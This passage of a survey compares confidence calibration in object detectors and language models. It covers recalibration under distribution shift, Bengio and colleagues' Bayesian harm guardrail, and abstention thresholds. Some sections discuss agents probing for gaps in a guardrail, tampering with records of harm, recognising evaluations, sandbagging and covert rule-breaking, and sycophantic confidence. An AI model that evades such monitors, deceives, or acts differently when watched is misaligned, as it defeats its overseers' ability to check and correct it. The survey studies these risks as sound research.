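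The proof also assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. The researchers note that a shift voids the guarantee, and they measured what happened when the guarantee no longer held. They tested two versions of the method on up to nine models. One recalibrates the token probability directly. The other first trains a small predictor to estimate agreement from the model's internal activity, then recalibrates its output.

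On one collection of mathematics problems, raw token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.10. Recalibrating them on problems from the same collection lowered the ECE to 0.045, but recalibrating on a different collection of mathematics problems raised it to 0.140. The learned predictor's ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.095 with the same change of collection, which was barely better than no repair.

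Both versions did better across languages. The researchers split one mathematics collection by language, for example into Romance languages and the rest, then calibrated on one group and tested on the other. ECE fell from 0.135 for raw token probabilities to 0.081 with the direct correction and 0.076 with the learned predictor. The correction may have carried over because translating a problem leaves its mathematics unchanged.

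An operator can also measure agreement among the model's answers separately for each question. With 100 extra answers per question, ECE was 0.035 in the mathematics test and 0.141 on factual questions. This approach has no fitted correction to go out of date, and it had the lowest average error in every shift that Zollo and colleagues tested. However, it takes about a hundred times as much computation per question and still can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

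### Keeping an early copy of the model

Guo and colleagues found that late training harmed calibration in an image classifier. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in several image classifiers and in language models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. Its repair freezes a copy of the model from the point where calibration was best, then continues training with a penalty for moving too far from the copy's predictions. A second penalty uses the copy's internal representation of each example to set a target, which is more confident for examples close to their category's average than for those near the border between categories.

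For language models, the copy was either the pretrained model or that model after 5 to 15 steps of fine-tuning. The repair is therefore meant to preserve calibration that pretraining produced.

Llama3-8B was fine-tuned with added penalties on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested on three other question sets. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 18.25% to 9.25% on the harder ARC-Challenge, from 6.72% to 2.50% on SciQ, and from 25.42% to 12.48% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge dropped by about two points. Fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge with the same penalties gave an ECE of 3.60% there, so more than half of the 9.25% is associated with training on ARC-Easy instead.

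The same paper also applies the repair to image classifiers, which allows a rare direct comparison between the two fields. ECE fell from 3.36% to 0.54% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and from 9.19% to 1.28% on CIFAR-100. Xie and colleagues then distorted the images with noise, blur, compression and changes in brightness. At every level of distortion, the repaired classifier had a lower ECE than most of the rival methods.

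The same idea helped in both settings, which suggests that late training causes some of the overconfidence in each. The shifts are quite different, though. Blurring a photograph of a ship makes the ship harder to recognise without changing the correct label, and the experimenter can increase the blur in steps. A new question set changes subject, wording and difficulty at once. The repair also did little to help distinguish images in unfamiliar collections from familiar ones, with an average AUROC only 1.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. Tests on classifiers also can't account for the objects a detector misses.

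### Familiar questions and other questions

The table below compares the errors. "No repair" means ordinary reinforcement learning for the two rewards, ordinary fine-tuning for the early copy, and unadjusted token probabilities for the rest. Figures that cover several question sets or models are averages.

| Repair | Fitted on → tested on | ECE, familiar questions, repaired | ECE after shift, no repair | ECE after shift, repaired |
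|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | HotpotQA → six other sets | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| CALIBER, 7B | Mathematics → GPQA, TriviaQA, SimpleQA | 0.028 | 0.572 | 0.157 |
| CALIBER, 30B | The same | 0.022 | 0.587 | 0.178 |
| Agreement, token probability | One mathematics set → another | 0.045 | 0.101 | 0.140 |
| Agreement, token probability | One factual set → another | 0.094 | 0.290 | 0.180 |
| Agreement, learned predictor | One mathematics set → another | 0.046 | 0.101 | 0.095 |
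| Agreement, learned predictor | One factual set → another | 0.119 | 0.290 | 0.157 |
| Temperature scaling | Alpaca → multiple choice | 0.042 | 0.171 | 0.170 |
| Bilevel training | Alpaca → multiple choice | 0.138 | 0.171 | 0.078 |
| Early copy | ARC-Easy → three other sets | 0.017 | 0.168 | 0.081 |

The repairs can't be ranked by comparing rows, because the models, questions and kinds of confidence differ. In most rows, the error on shifted questions is several times the error on familiar ones. Bilevel training is the exception, mainly because it did poorly on familiar questions.

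Only temperature scaling from Alpaca and recalibrated token probabilities in mathematics failed. Both adjust an existing score without using the question, so if a score of 0.9 means something different on the new questions, the correction can't account for the difference. The two rewards, bilevel training and the early copy all changed the model itself and kept a good part of their benefit. This pattern is suggestive at best, since recalibrated token probabilities did help on factual questions, and an average can hide a bad result such as CALIBER's on SimpleQA.

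Nearly all of these shifts are from one public question set to another. The questions are short and have checkable answers, and the largest model has 30 billion parameters. Developers may also rewrite a deployed model's instructions, connect it to tools or replace it with a new version. Any of these changes can alter the scores even if users keep asking the same questions. Finlay and colleagues leave tool use and longer conversations to future work.

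An operator needs labelled outputs from actual use to check whether a repair still works after such a change. With enough of them, the operator could also refit the correction. In tests by Jin and colleagues, temperature scaling on matching questions had about half the error of the best method trained on Alpaca. Collecting these labels is practical for a chatbot that answers thousands of similar questions a day, but much less so for rare requests or for answers that nobody can check until they have caused harm.

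## A proposed guardrail that acts on a model's estimate of harm

Some researchers want to use a model's probability in cases that nobody can check until harm has been done. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail for an AI agent. Before the agent acts, a separate model estimates the probability that the proposed action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The separate model is an oracle, meaning it answers questions but does not act.

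A low number lets the action through, so the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low.

### Theories and their weights

The oracle works with a list of theories about the world. Each theory τ gives a probability to any observation, and to harm after any action. It starts with a prior probability P(τ), and Bayes' rule then raises or lowers its weight according to how well it predicted the data D:

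$$P(\tau \mid D) \;\propto\; P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)$$

The result is the theory's posterior probability. The obvious estimate of harm is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors.

Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's computers proposes to run a clean-up script, and the guardrail's threshold is 5%. Three theories about the script fit the data (the figures are invented).

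| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: it deletes only temporary files | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B: it also slows other programs | 8% | 1% | 0.0008 |
| C: it deletes patient records | 2% | 40% | 0.0080 |

The products add up to an average of 0.0097, or about 1%, so the script passes. If theory C is true, the real risk is 40%.

If the prior is right, the average is still perfectly calibrated, but an operator deciding on one irreversible action wants a limit on the risk under whichever theory is true. Bengio and Cohen's team therefore take the theory with the largest product in the last column and use that theory's probability of harm. Here that is theory C, whose probability of harm is 40%, so the guardrail blocks the script.

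They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If all the members are equally plausible, the highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the right member's. Weighting each estimate by the theory's posterior prevents a far-fetched theory from blocking everything. If more data cut theory C's posterior to 0.2% and raised A's to 91.8%, A would have the largest product and the script would pass.

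### What the two bounds assume

The first bound assumes that observations are independent draws from one source, that no two theories make the same predictions about them, and that the true theory τ* is on the list with a prior above zero. Given enough data, τ* then has the highest posterior and keeps it. Write h(τ) for the probability of harm under theory τ, and τ̃ for the cautious theory with the largest product. Then

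$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tau^*).$$

The first step holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) shows that the real risk is no higher than the cautious estimate. We can't tell from the theorem how much data is enough.

An agent's observations aren't independent, because each action affects what it sees next. A second bound drops that assumption. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it kept. With a probability of at least about

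$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{P(\tau^*)},$$

this estimate is never below the real risk, at any step or for any action. Bad luck in the data can lower the true theory's posterior, but the chance that it ever falls below α is at most α divided by its prior.

If the true theory in the hospital example started with a prior of one-third, an α of 1% gives a guarantee of 97%. Theory C stays on the list, so the guardrail blocks the script. Raising α to 5% lowers the guarantee to 85% and removes theory C from the list, so the script passes with a harm estimate of 1%.

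Nobody knows the true theory's prior probability in a real setting, and it may be tiny. With a million equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee requires an α of one in 20 million. The guardrail would then keep theories that the data had almost ruled out, and any of them could block an action.

### A bandit that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small simulation, a "bandit" problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards. Each action has ten random yes-or-no features. An action's average reward is the number of places where both its features and a hidden string of ten yes-or-no values have a "yes". Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a theory. The agent has up to 25 turns. The setup deliberately puts reward and safety in conflict, because the agent favours actions with higher expected rewards, but the bandit explodes and ends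 the episode if a reward exceeds a set limit.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each kind of guardrail, including one that had access to the hidden string and therefore the exact risk. With a threshold of 10%, even this guardrail allowed frequent explosions. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is 93%, so a threshold for single actions does little to limit the risk over a whole episode.

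A guardrail that used the plain average had no explosions when the threshold was strict and many when it was loose. The results for the second bound depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like the plain average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

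The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious bound to the average at settings where the agent can still get something done. The guarantee is also weak at those settings. Each string has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001. A 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005, which is near the end of the range where the guardrail rejected almost everything.

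In another 10,000 episodes, the agent chose actions at random without a guardrail, and the researchers compared the cautious estimate with the real risk. At larger values of α, the estimate was too low much less often than the theorem allows. But for actions with a real risk of 50%, it was usually too low. The good overall figure came from the less dangerous actions, much as accurate scores on worthless boxes can make an object detector's calibration look better than it is.

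### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and others included the guardrail in a wider proposal for Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, is developing the system. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate aim is to build a tool that attaches to existing commercial models.

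*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed safety argument. Its predictor is a neural network trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, and two features of the training are meant to keep it honest. The first is contextualisation. If a web page states X, the training data record that the page states it, and the network has to estimate separately whether X is true. This should keep the network from adopting common misconceptions, as base models can.

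The second is consequence invariance. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it, so it gives the network no incentive to steer events. Developers may train the network on whether a past plan led to an accident, but they may not favour a version of it because its answers would lead to outcomes they like.

The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an output, p₁, with the risk of withholding it, p₀:

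$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\; \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

The guardrail withholds the output if Δ reaches a threshold. It can make the same comparison for an agent's actions if there is a safe default. In the hospital example, suppose the risk is 0.1% if nobody runs the script. The average estimate of 0.97% then gives a Δ of 2.3, a nearly tenfold increase in the odds of harm, so a threshold of 1 blocks the script. The rule is more lenient when the background risk is high. An action that raises the risk from 30% to 50% has a Δ of only 0.85 and passes.

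This estimate is the average over theories. The 2026 design pairs it with a conservative threshold, instead of replacing the average with a cautious bound as the 2024 paper did.

Small increases can also add up. If 1,000 outputs each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the risk would go from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole deployment, but the rule for single outputs doesn't ensure that the system stays within it. They make the further assumption that it does, which developers would have to check for each use.

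The published evidence doesn't yet support LawZero's claim that Scientist AI is "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and gives requirements for contextualisation but no algorithm. Neither paper tests the guardrail on a language model.

### A missing theory

If theory C had never been on the list, the highest risk estimate from the remaining theories would be 1%, and the script would pass. More data wouldn't help, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the theories already on the list.

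The posterior can even put nearly all its probability on a false theory. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. Say the chance of heads is 70% under one theory and 30% under the other. Getting 55 heads in 100 tosses would be ordinary for a fair coin, but it favours the 70% theory by nearly 5,000 to 1. As the tosses continue, the posterior keeps swinging between putting nearly all its probability on one false theory and putting it on the other.

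The 2024 paper responds that, with independent data, the posterior will at least settle on the theories closest to the truth. Here it never settles on either theory because the two are equally close. Closeness is also measured on the observed data, so a theory that predicts ordinary events well may be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

The 2026 proposal expands the list of theories to include any causal model that someone could write in words, mathematics or code, and gives shorter ones a higher prior. The true theory is then much less likely to be missing. But the longer list also spreads the prior over far more theories, and under the 2024 bound a smaller prior for the true theory means a smaller α and more blocked actions.

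Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor by the risk that the ideal posterior assigns to using it, because nobody knows the true risk. They say their theorems don't settle whether a finite dataset contains enough information for that posterior to identify the relevant hazards.

### An approximate calculation

Nobody can compute a posterior over every possible causal model, so a neural network has to approximate it. In 2024, the researchers listed this approximation as an open problem, along with how to find the cautious theory quickly enough at run time.

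Their later reply is to leave a margin for error. If the network's estimate is within 2 percentage points of the ideal one, an operator who wants a limit of 5% should accept only estimates below 3%. But she has to know how large the error is, and most of the methods for repairing language models' confidence had errors several times larger on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The accuracy argument also applies to the usual mix of queries as a whole, so the network can still be confident and wrong on rare ones.

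An agent that searches for a way past the guardrail can make a rare error likely to occur. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The 2024 paper raises the question of how to keep an agent from learning such loopholes, and the 2026 paper does not cover adversarial queries.

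The main theorem of 2026 addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor which systematically underestimates harm. It groups possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply this share within a group. Then

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C \times R.$$

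Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, and training gives no signal that favours them. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the probability of them all happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

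Independence is doubtful here. A detector in fog can miss the same pedestrian in frame after frame, and a predictor that doesn't recognise one sign of distress may misjudge it in thousands of conversations. The researchers concede that the rarity argument can fail if the network's weights can change in ways that produce harmful errors but barely affect the loss. In practice, neither C nor R can be computed directly. Tests could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but they can't establish on their own that R is small.

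*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises another objection by arguing that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to an agent more powerful than the filter. If the guardrail is as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. One reason is that the agent plans and acts, which Scientist AI is designed not to do, but the operator would then have to pay for two highly capable systems.

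### Harm with no track record

Checking a claimed risk of one in a million takes about three million independent actions without harm, by the same arithmetic as in the lidar tests. Nobody can collect that record for a catastrophe. The Bayesian approach tries to avoid needing such a record by estimating the risk from theories tested on more common events. The 2026 paper assumes that the causal mechanisms behind future events also produced past events. That assumption is reasonable for the laws of physics, but harder to rely on for the behaviour of a new kind of AI agent, where the data may provide little evidence about which mechanism is at work.

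Some theories make the same predictions about everything observed so far and differ only about a harm that hasn't happened. The data can't distinguish them, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. The second bound covers this case as long as α is small enough to keep the true theory on the list, but the first doesn't, because it requires theories with distinct predictions.

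Bengio and colleagues apply this to an agent that might tamper with the records of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and a second predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish the two theories. If the agent corrupts the records, the new data will favour the second theory, which is wrong. A guardrail with a small α keeps both theories in consideration from the start, so it can block the first attempt at tampering, provided tampering counts as harm under the correct theory.

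The guardrail can be too cautious. Some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and the researchers haven't established a limit on how often these theories would block useful work. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to rule such theories out. They also leave for future work how the guardrail would get information about harm. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the estimate may therefore depend mostly on the prior, and a long record of harmless actions wouldn't show that the prior was wrong.

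## Which failures recur and where the comparison breaks down

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail is still mostly theory, but researchers have measured the confidence of detectors and language models often enough to compare the two. Five problems have occurred in both fields. In the table, support is "direct" if someone has measured the whole pattern, "partial" if they have measured only part of it or found it in only some systems, and "missing" if nobody has measured it.

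| Pattern | Detectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls less than accuracy on harder inputs | Partial: on the same street scenes, Faster R-CNN was overconfident and ATSS underconfident | Direct: from the easiest to the hardest version of LifeEval, the real probability fell by 82 points and stated confidence by 46 |
| A threshold set in one condition lets through more errors in another, even where ranking holds | Direct: Patel and Jung's lidar threshold went from 9% wrong detections to 17% in rain, with almost the same AUROC | Partial: wrong answers rose from 16% to 46% of those accepted on a new question set, but AUROC fell too |
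| Recalibration works best on data like the fitting data | Direct: a detector's error of 12.8 fell to 1.3 with matching photographs and rose to 14.2 with others | Direct: Llama 3.1's ECE of 0.178 fell to 0.022 with matching questions and rose to 0.251 with others |
| Nothing scores an output that is missing | Direct: a camera detector missed 58% of objects | Partial: error rates for extracting names from text include omissions but don't separate them |
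| The measured value depends on the protocol | Direct: fake one-pixel detections cut the calibration error from 15.1 to 0.9 | Direct: a different prompt changed which kind of confidence was better calibrated in 8 of 20 settings |

### Harder inputs

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets, with tasks including trivia, multiple choice and extracting names from text. Average confidence stayed between 74% and 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3% to 80%. ECE was higher on the tasks where the models made more errors.

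The detector evidence is more mixed, perhaps because a detector can fail by missing an object. Some of the extra errors it makes in fog are missed objects, so the scores on the boxes it still draws can stay fairly accurate. A language model that has to answer every question gives wrong answers instead, and these are included when its confidence is compared with its accuracy.

### A threshold moved to other questions

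A threshold usually works on new questions from the same source. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set a threshold on one half of a test set, and the abstention rate on the other half differed from the intended rate by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles the lidar test. Qwen3-14B answered factual questions, and a second version of the model, trained as a "selector", judged whether each answer was right. The researchers recalibrated the selector's scores on 500 TriviaQA questions and released only answers that scored above a threshold. They then applied the same selector, recalibration and thresholds to NQ-Open.

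| Threshold | Highest error share if scores are calibrated | Wrong answers, TriviaQA | Wrong answers, NQ-Open | Questions answered, TriviaQA | Questions answered, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% | 16.2% | 45.7% | 41% | 14.7% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 11.3% | 33.8% | 20.9% | 4.3% |

The system became more cautious on NQ-Open, answering far fewer questions, but its errors still exceeded both limits. The NQ-Open figures at 0.85 come from only about 21 answers in each of three training runs.

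The true error shares are also probably lower than the table shows, because the grading accepted only answers that matched a reference text. A reviewer who checked 150 responses with ChatGPT's help found that 40 of the 62 marked wrong were right. That sample wasn't representative. The grading mistakes in it were spread almost evenly over the two question sets, so they don't obviously explain the increase.

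The selector's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.787, so worse ranking may account for part of the increase. Results from Kotte suggest that the threshold could fail even if the ranking had not worsened. For sampled confidence, the average AUROC was 0.816 on TriviaQA and 0.805 on NQ-Open, but the models got 44% of the TriviaQA questions wrong and 80% of the NQ-Open ones. If 10% of the answers that a threshold accepts on TriviaQA are wrong, and it accepts the same shares of correct and wrong answers on NQ-Open, then 37% of the answers it accepts on NQ-Open will be wrong. The same arithmetic explained much of the lidar threshold's failure in rain.

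A moved threshold can also be too strict. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that answered only if the recalibrated probability of being right was above 0.75. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the models answered 29% of the questions, and the published scores imply that only about half of those answers were right. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the models answered 11%, and nearly 90% of those answers were right. An operator who moved the threshold that way would see very few errors and might not notice how many good answers the system withheld.

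Kotte chose thresholds with a statistical guarantee, and in the main run they all stayed within their limits on new data from the same source. On a different dataset, 14 of 16 exceeded a limit of 10% errors. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the outputs there, which restricts what any threshold can achieve. If a share μ of right-or-wrong outputs is wrong and the limit is α, even a perfect score that rejects only wrong outputs has to reject at least

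$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them all. With 400 wrong outputs in 1,000 and a limit of 10%, it must reject 333, leaving 67 wrong outputs among 667. When 84% are wrong, it must reject 82%. An engineer can do this calculation before choosing a threshold, but needs some labelled outputs from the new setting to estimate μ.

Changing only the proportions of different kinds of questions can push a model's error rate over its limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) set one threshold for a mixture of question groups and then altered the mixture, and the models exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds for each group, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on a set of science questions, but the share of questions they answered fell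 by 22 to 37 percentage points. The separate camera thresholds for each kind of weather had a similar drawback, since they caused more false alarms.

### Guarantees after the move

None of these studies guarantees an error rate for a fixed threshold in an unfamiliar domain. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied Learn then Test, the method used to set the lidar thresholds, to small language models that choose from a list of options. With the best score, the models exceeded a 10% limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests under shift. The researchers state that no guarantee is possible for shifts they haven't sampled.

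*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) does prove a bound that covers a shift. Let F(t) be the chance that the system releases a wrong answer at threshold t. Then

$$F_{\text{new}}(t) \le F_{\text{old}}(t) + d,$$

where d is the largest increase in that chance at any threshold. An operator can't measure d without labelled answers from the new domain. The resulting limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold may still exceed it.

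An operator may also want the system to answer a minimum share of questions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues prove in *Certify or Refuse* (2026) that no procedure can certify both promises across a broad class of unknown shifts, however much data it has. Their method works under stronger assumptions about the shift. When they tested it on a shift from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news, it returned a refusal instead of a certificate.

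An operator can guarantee a limit on the error rate if it eventually learns whether every answer was right, including the ones the system withheld. Kotte tested a monitor that used this feedback, and it stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers by withholding answers whenever it couldn't certify the error rate. Kotte also proves that, with feedback on released answers alone, no procedure that sometimes releases answers can guarantee the limit under arbitrary shift. A company that checks only the answers it sends to customers has only this partial feedback.

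### Recalibration after a model update

Jin and colleagues' temperature scaling failed when they fitted it on the wrong questions. A correction can also stop working when the developer changes the model. Moon compared four models before and after preference optimisation, the type of post-training that includes DPO. On the same multiple-choice questions, this training made the models 9 percentage points more overconfident on average, while accuracy fell by only half a point.

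After the update, the ranking of answers hardly changed, but the temperature needed to correct the scores rose from 2.19 to 3.57 for one model and from 1.49 to 2.66 for another. A developer who kept the old temperature would therefore leave the new model overconfident. Detectors have the same problem in principle, so an engineer who retrains one has to check its scores again.

Despite the evidence against relying on corrections in new conditions, they sometimes help. Isotonic regression fitted in clear weather helped a camera detector in synthetic fog. Saeed and colleagues used fine-tuning and temperature scaling to lower their language models' calibration error under shift from 0.289 to 0.087, even though they fitted the temperature on familiar data. The result combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much temperature scaling contributed.

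### Names and options left out

A language model that extracts names from a document can fail much as an object detector does, by listing a name that isn't there or missing one that is. Kotte measured such errors with one minus F1, a standard measure that combines the share of listed names that are correct with the share of names in the document that the model found. The average error was between 36% and 54% on three collections.

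In these tests, each confidence score applied to a whole list. On CoNLL, a collection of news text, scores based on token probability had an AUROC of about 0.54, so they barely distinguished good lists from bad ones. Sampled confidence reached 0.71. Since the error measure combines omissions and false entries, we don't know whether the scores detected either kind of error reliably. In a contract review, leaving a liability clause off the list could matter far more than including a false one.

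A related problem arises when a model must pick from a list that doesn't include the right option. Its probabilities still add up to 1, so a wrong option must rank first. Saeed and colleagues included such questions, which no model could answer correctly, in their tests of shift.

### A stated domain and an answer key

The manufacturer of a driving system can specify the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the car may drive itself. Engineers can record footage in those conditions and pay people to draw boxes around the objects in it. The labels contain mistakes, and two testers may disagree on how closely a box must fit, but they can usually agree on whether there was a pedestrian.

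A general language model has no comparable boundary. One user may ask it to translate a menu and the next to advise on a merger, and the second request may have no agreed answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that many benchmarks already contain what is needed to measure calibration, but that researchers still have to define confidence and correctness for open-ended text. A report can contain 30 true statements and one dangerous mistake, and a single label for the whole report would not show both.

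Rare actions cause another difficulty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that frontier models in automated systems can take actions with very low probability, which ordinary calibration measures won't detect. If an agent takes a harmful action once in 10,000 runs, the run with that action can add at most 0.0001 to the ECE. A rare object on the road can have a similarly small effect on an average, but a test engineer can at least put that object in front of the camera.

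These differences depend on how a company uses the model. Saeed and colleagues studied models that route support tickets or classify messages by choosing from a fixed list. A company can describe that job in advance and label a sample of its messages, so these models are much more like a detector than an open-ended assistant is.

### Confidence that depends on the conversation

Unlike a lidar detector, a language model can be told in words how cautious to be. A sentence in its prompt can change its behaviour a great deal, but not necessarily as intended. Moon told models that they would earn 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and a stated amount t for abstaining. A model then does best by answering when its probability of being right is above t.

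At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Someone who tested only one threshold might have concluded from the 91% that the models were applying the threshold.

Moon also told the models how likely their answers were to be right. In cases where the rule required different decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, raising the threshold should have changed the models' probability of answering by 100 percentage points. After adjusting for cases where the decision should have stayed the same, the average change was under 4 points. Ordinary software at least applies the same cut-off every time, even if the scores it receives are wrong.

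Training a model to follow the threshold did not reliably fix this. One model learned to answer only 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. With the added instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered 93% to 94%. An operator might add such a line just to save screen space.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that post-training can make models sycophantic, so that they adjust their confidence to agree with a user. If a user says "I'm sure it was 1878", the model may then answer 1878 with more confidence, even though the user has given no evidence for it.

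Training rewards and test scores can also encourage unjustified confidence. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, which is more than admitting uncertainty earns. The Brier reward used by Damani and colleagues reduces that incentive. Detectors also learn from their losses, but they aren't rewarded for pleasing users or giving persuasive explanations.

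### When a model recognises a test

A detector processes an image the same way whether it comes from a test set or a car, but a language model may respond to cues in the text that it is being tested and change its answer. Its confidence during testing could then be a poor guide to its confidence in use, even if the questions are otherwise identical.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, and a group of people reached 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Models were also much better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

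This result shows that models can recognise many tests when asked directly, but not how often they consider that they might be in a test when nobody asks, or whether doing so affects their behaviour.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being evaluated. The experiments gave causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so a model could do well partly because it recognises the test.

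Neither study measured confidence reports, so by the standard used in the table, there is no support for the claim that models report different confidence when they recognise that they are being tested. The effect is plausible because smaller changes in context, such as whose message contains the answer, change stated confidence.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is right 70% of the time. It states 70% confidence when it recognises a test and 90% otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the test questions, its average confidence in the test is 74%, only 4 points above its accuracy. In real use, where it never thinks it is in a test, it always states 90%, so the gap is 20 points. With more test questions, the estimate of the 4-point gap would become more precise but no closer to 20.

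The error could also go in the other direction, since a model trained on exams that reward guessing might state more confidence in an exam than elsewhere. Token probabilities wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, because the model computes them from the same text that reveals it is being tested.

A tester could put the same questions in an exam and in ordinary requests, then compare the model's confidence. But the change of wording could move the scores even if the model didn't recognise the exam as a test. Testers could instead grade a sample of answers from real use, which avoids exam clues, but they would have to check those answers without an answer key. This also wouldn't show why the confidence differed, although an operator may not need the reason to see that the test was misleading.

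### Second answers and explanations

The flexibility of language models also makes them easier to check than detectors. A user can sample several answers from one model and compare them, whereas a single detector normally returns the same boxes each time it processes an image, so engineers have to train an ensemble to get predictions they can compare. In tests by Kotte, confidence based on sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.62 for the best score based on token probability.

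A language model can also give a reason for its doubt. One coding agent that reviewed a patch named the function that would make it fail. An engineer could check that claim in the code, whereas no one can tell what is wrong from a detector's low score on a distant shape. The explanation may be false, but a false explanation that someone can check is less dangerous than a high confidence percentage with no reasons to support it.

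Better selection can carry over to new questions even when calibration doesn't. At a threshold of 0.65 on NQ-Open, 45.7% of the answers released by Terven and colleagues' trained selector were wrong, compared with 63.2% when they used the original model's recalibrated scores. Both error rates exceeded the intended limit, but the selector achieved the lower one without any labelled NQ-Open questions.

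Larger models and reasoning models also sometimes do better. In LifeEval, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much more than chat models did. Under Moon's scoring rule with t = 0.75, all 12 smaller models would have scored higher by never answering, while OLMo 2 32B gained from answering. When given the probability of being right, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded clearly to the threshold, but the threshold barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

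Larger models don't necessarily follow an instructed confidence threshold. According to Moon, four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a model that never answered. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model gave its own confidence too little weight relative to the threshold. When its confidence rose by one percentage point, that offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold.

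## What a frontier safety case could credit

"Confidence" has two meanings in discussions of safety cases. A model's confidence concerns one of its outputs, for example whether a date it gave is right. An assessor's confidence is how strongly the person judging a safety case believes one of its claims, for example that deploying the model poses no unacceptable risk.

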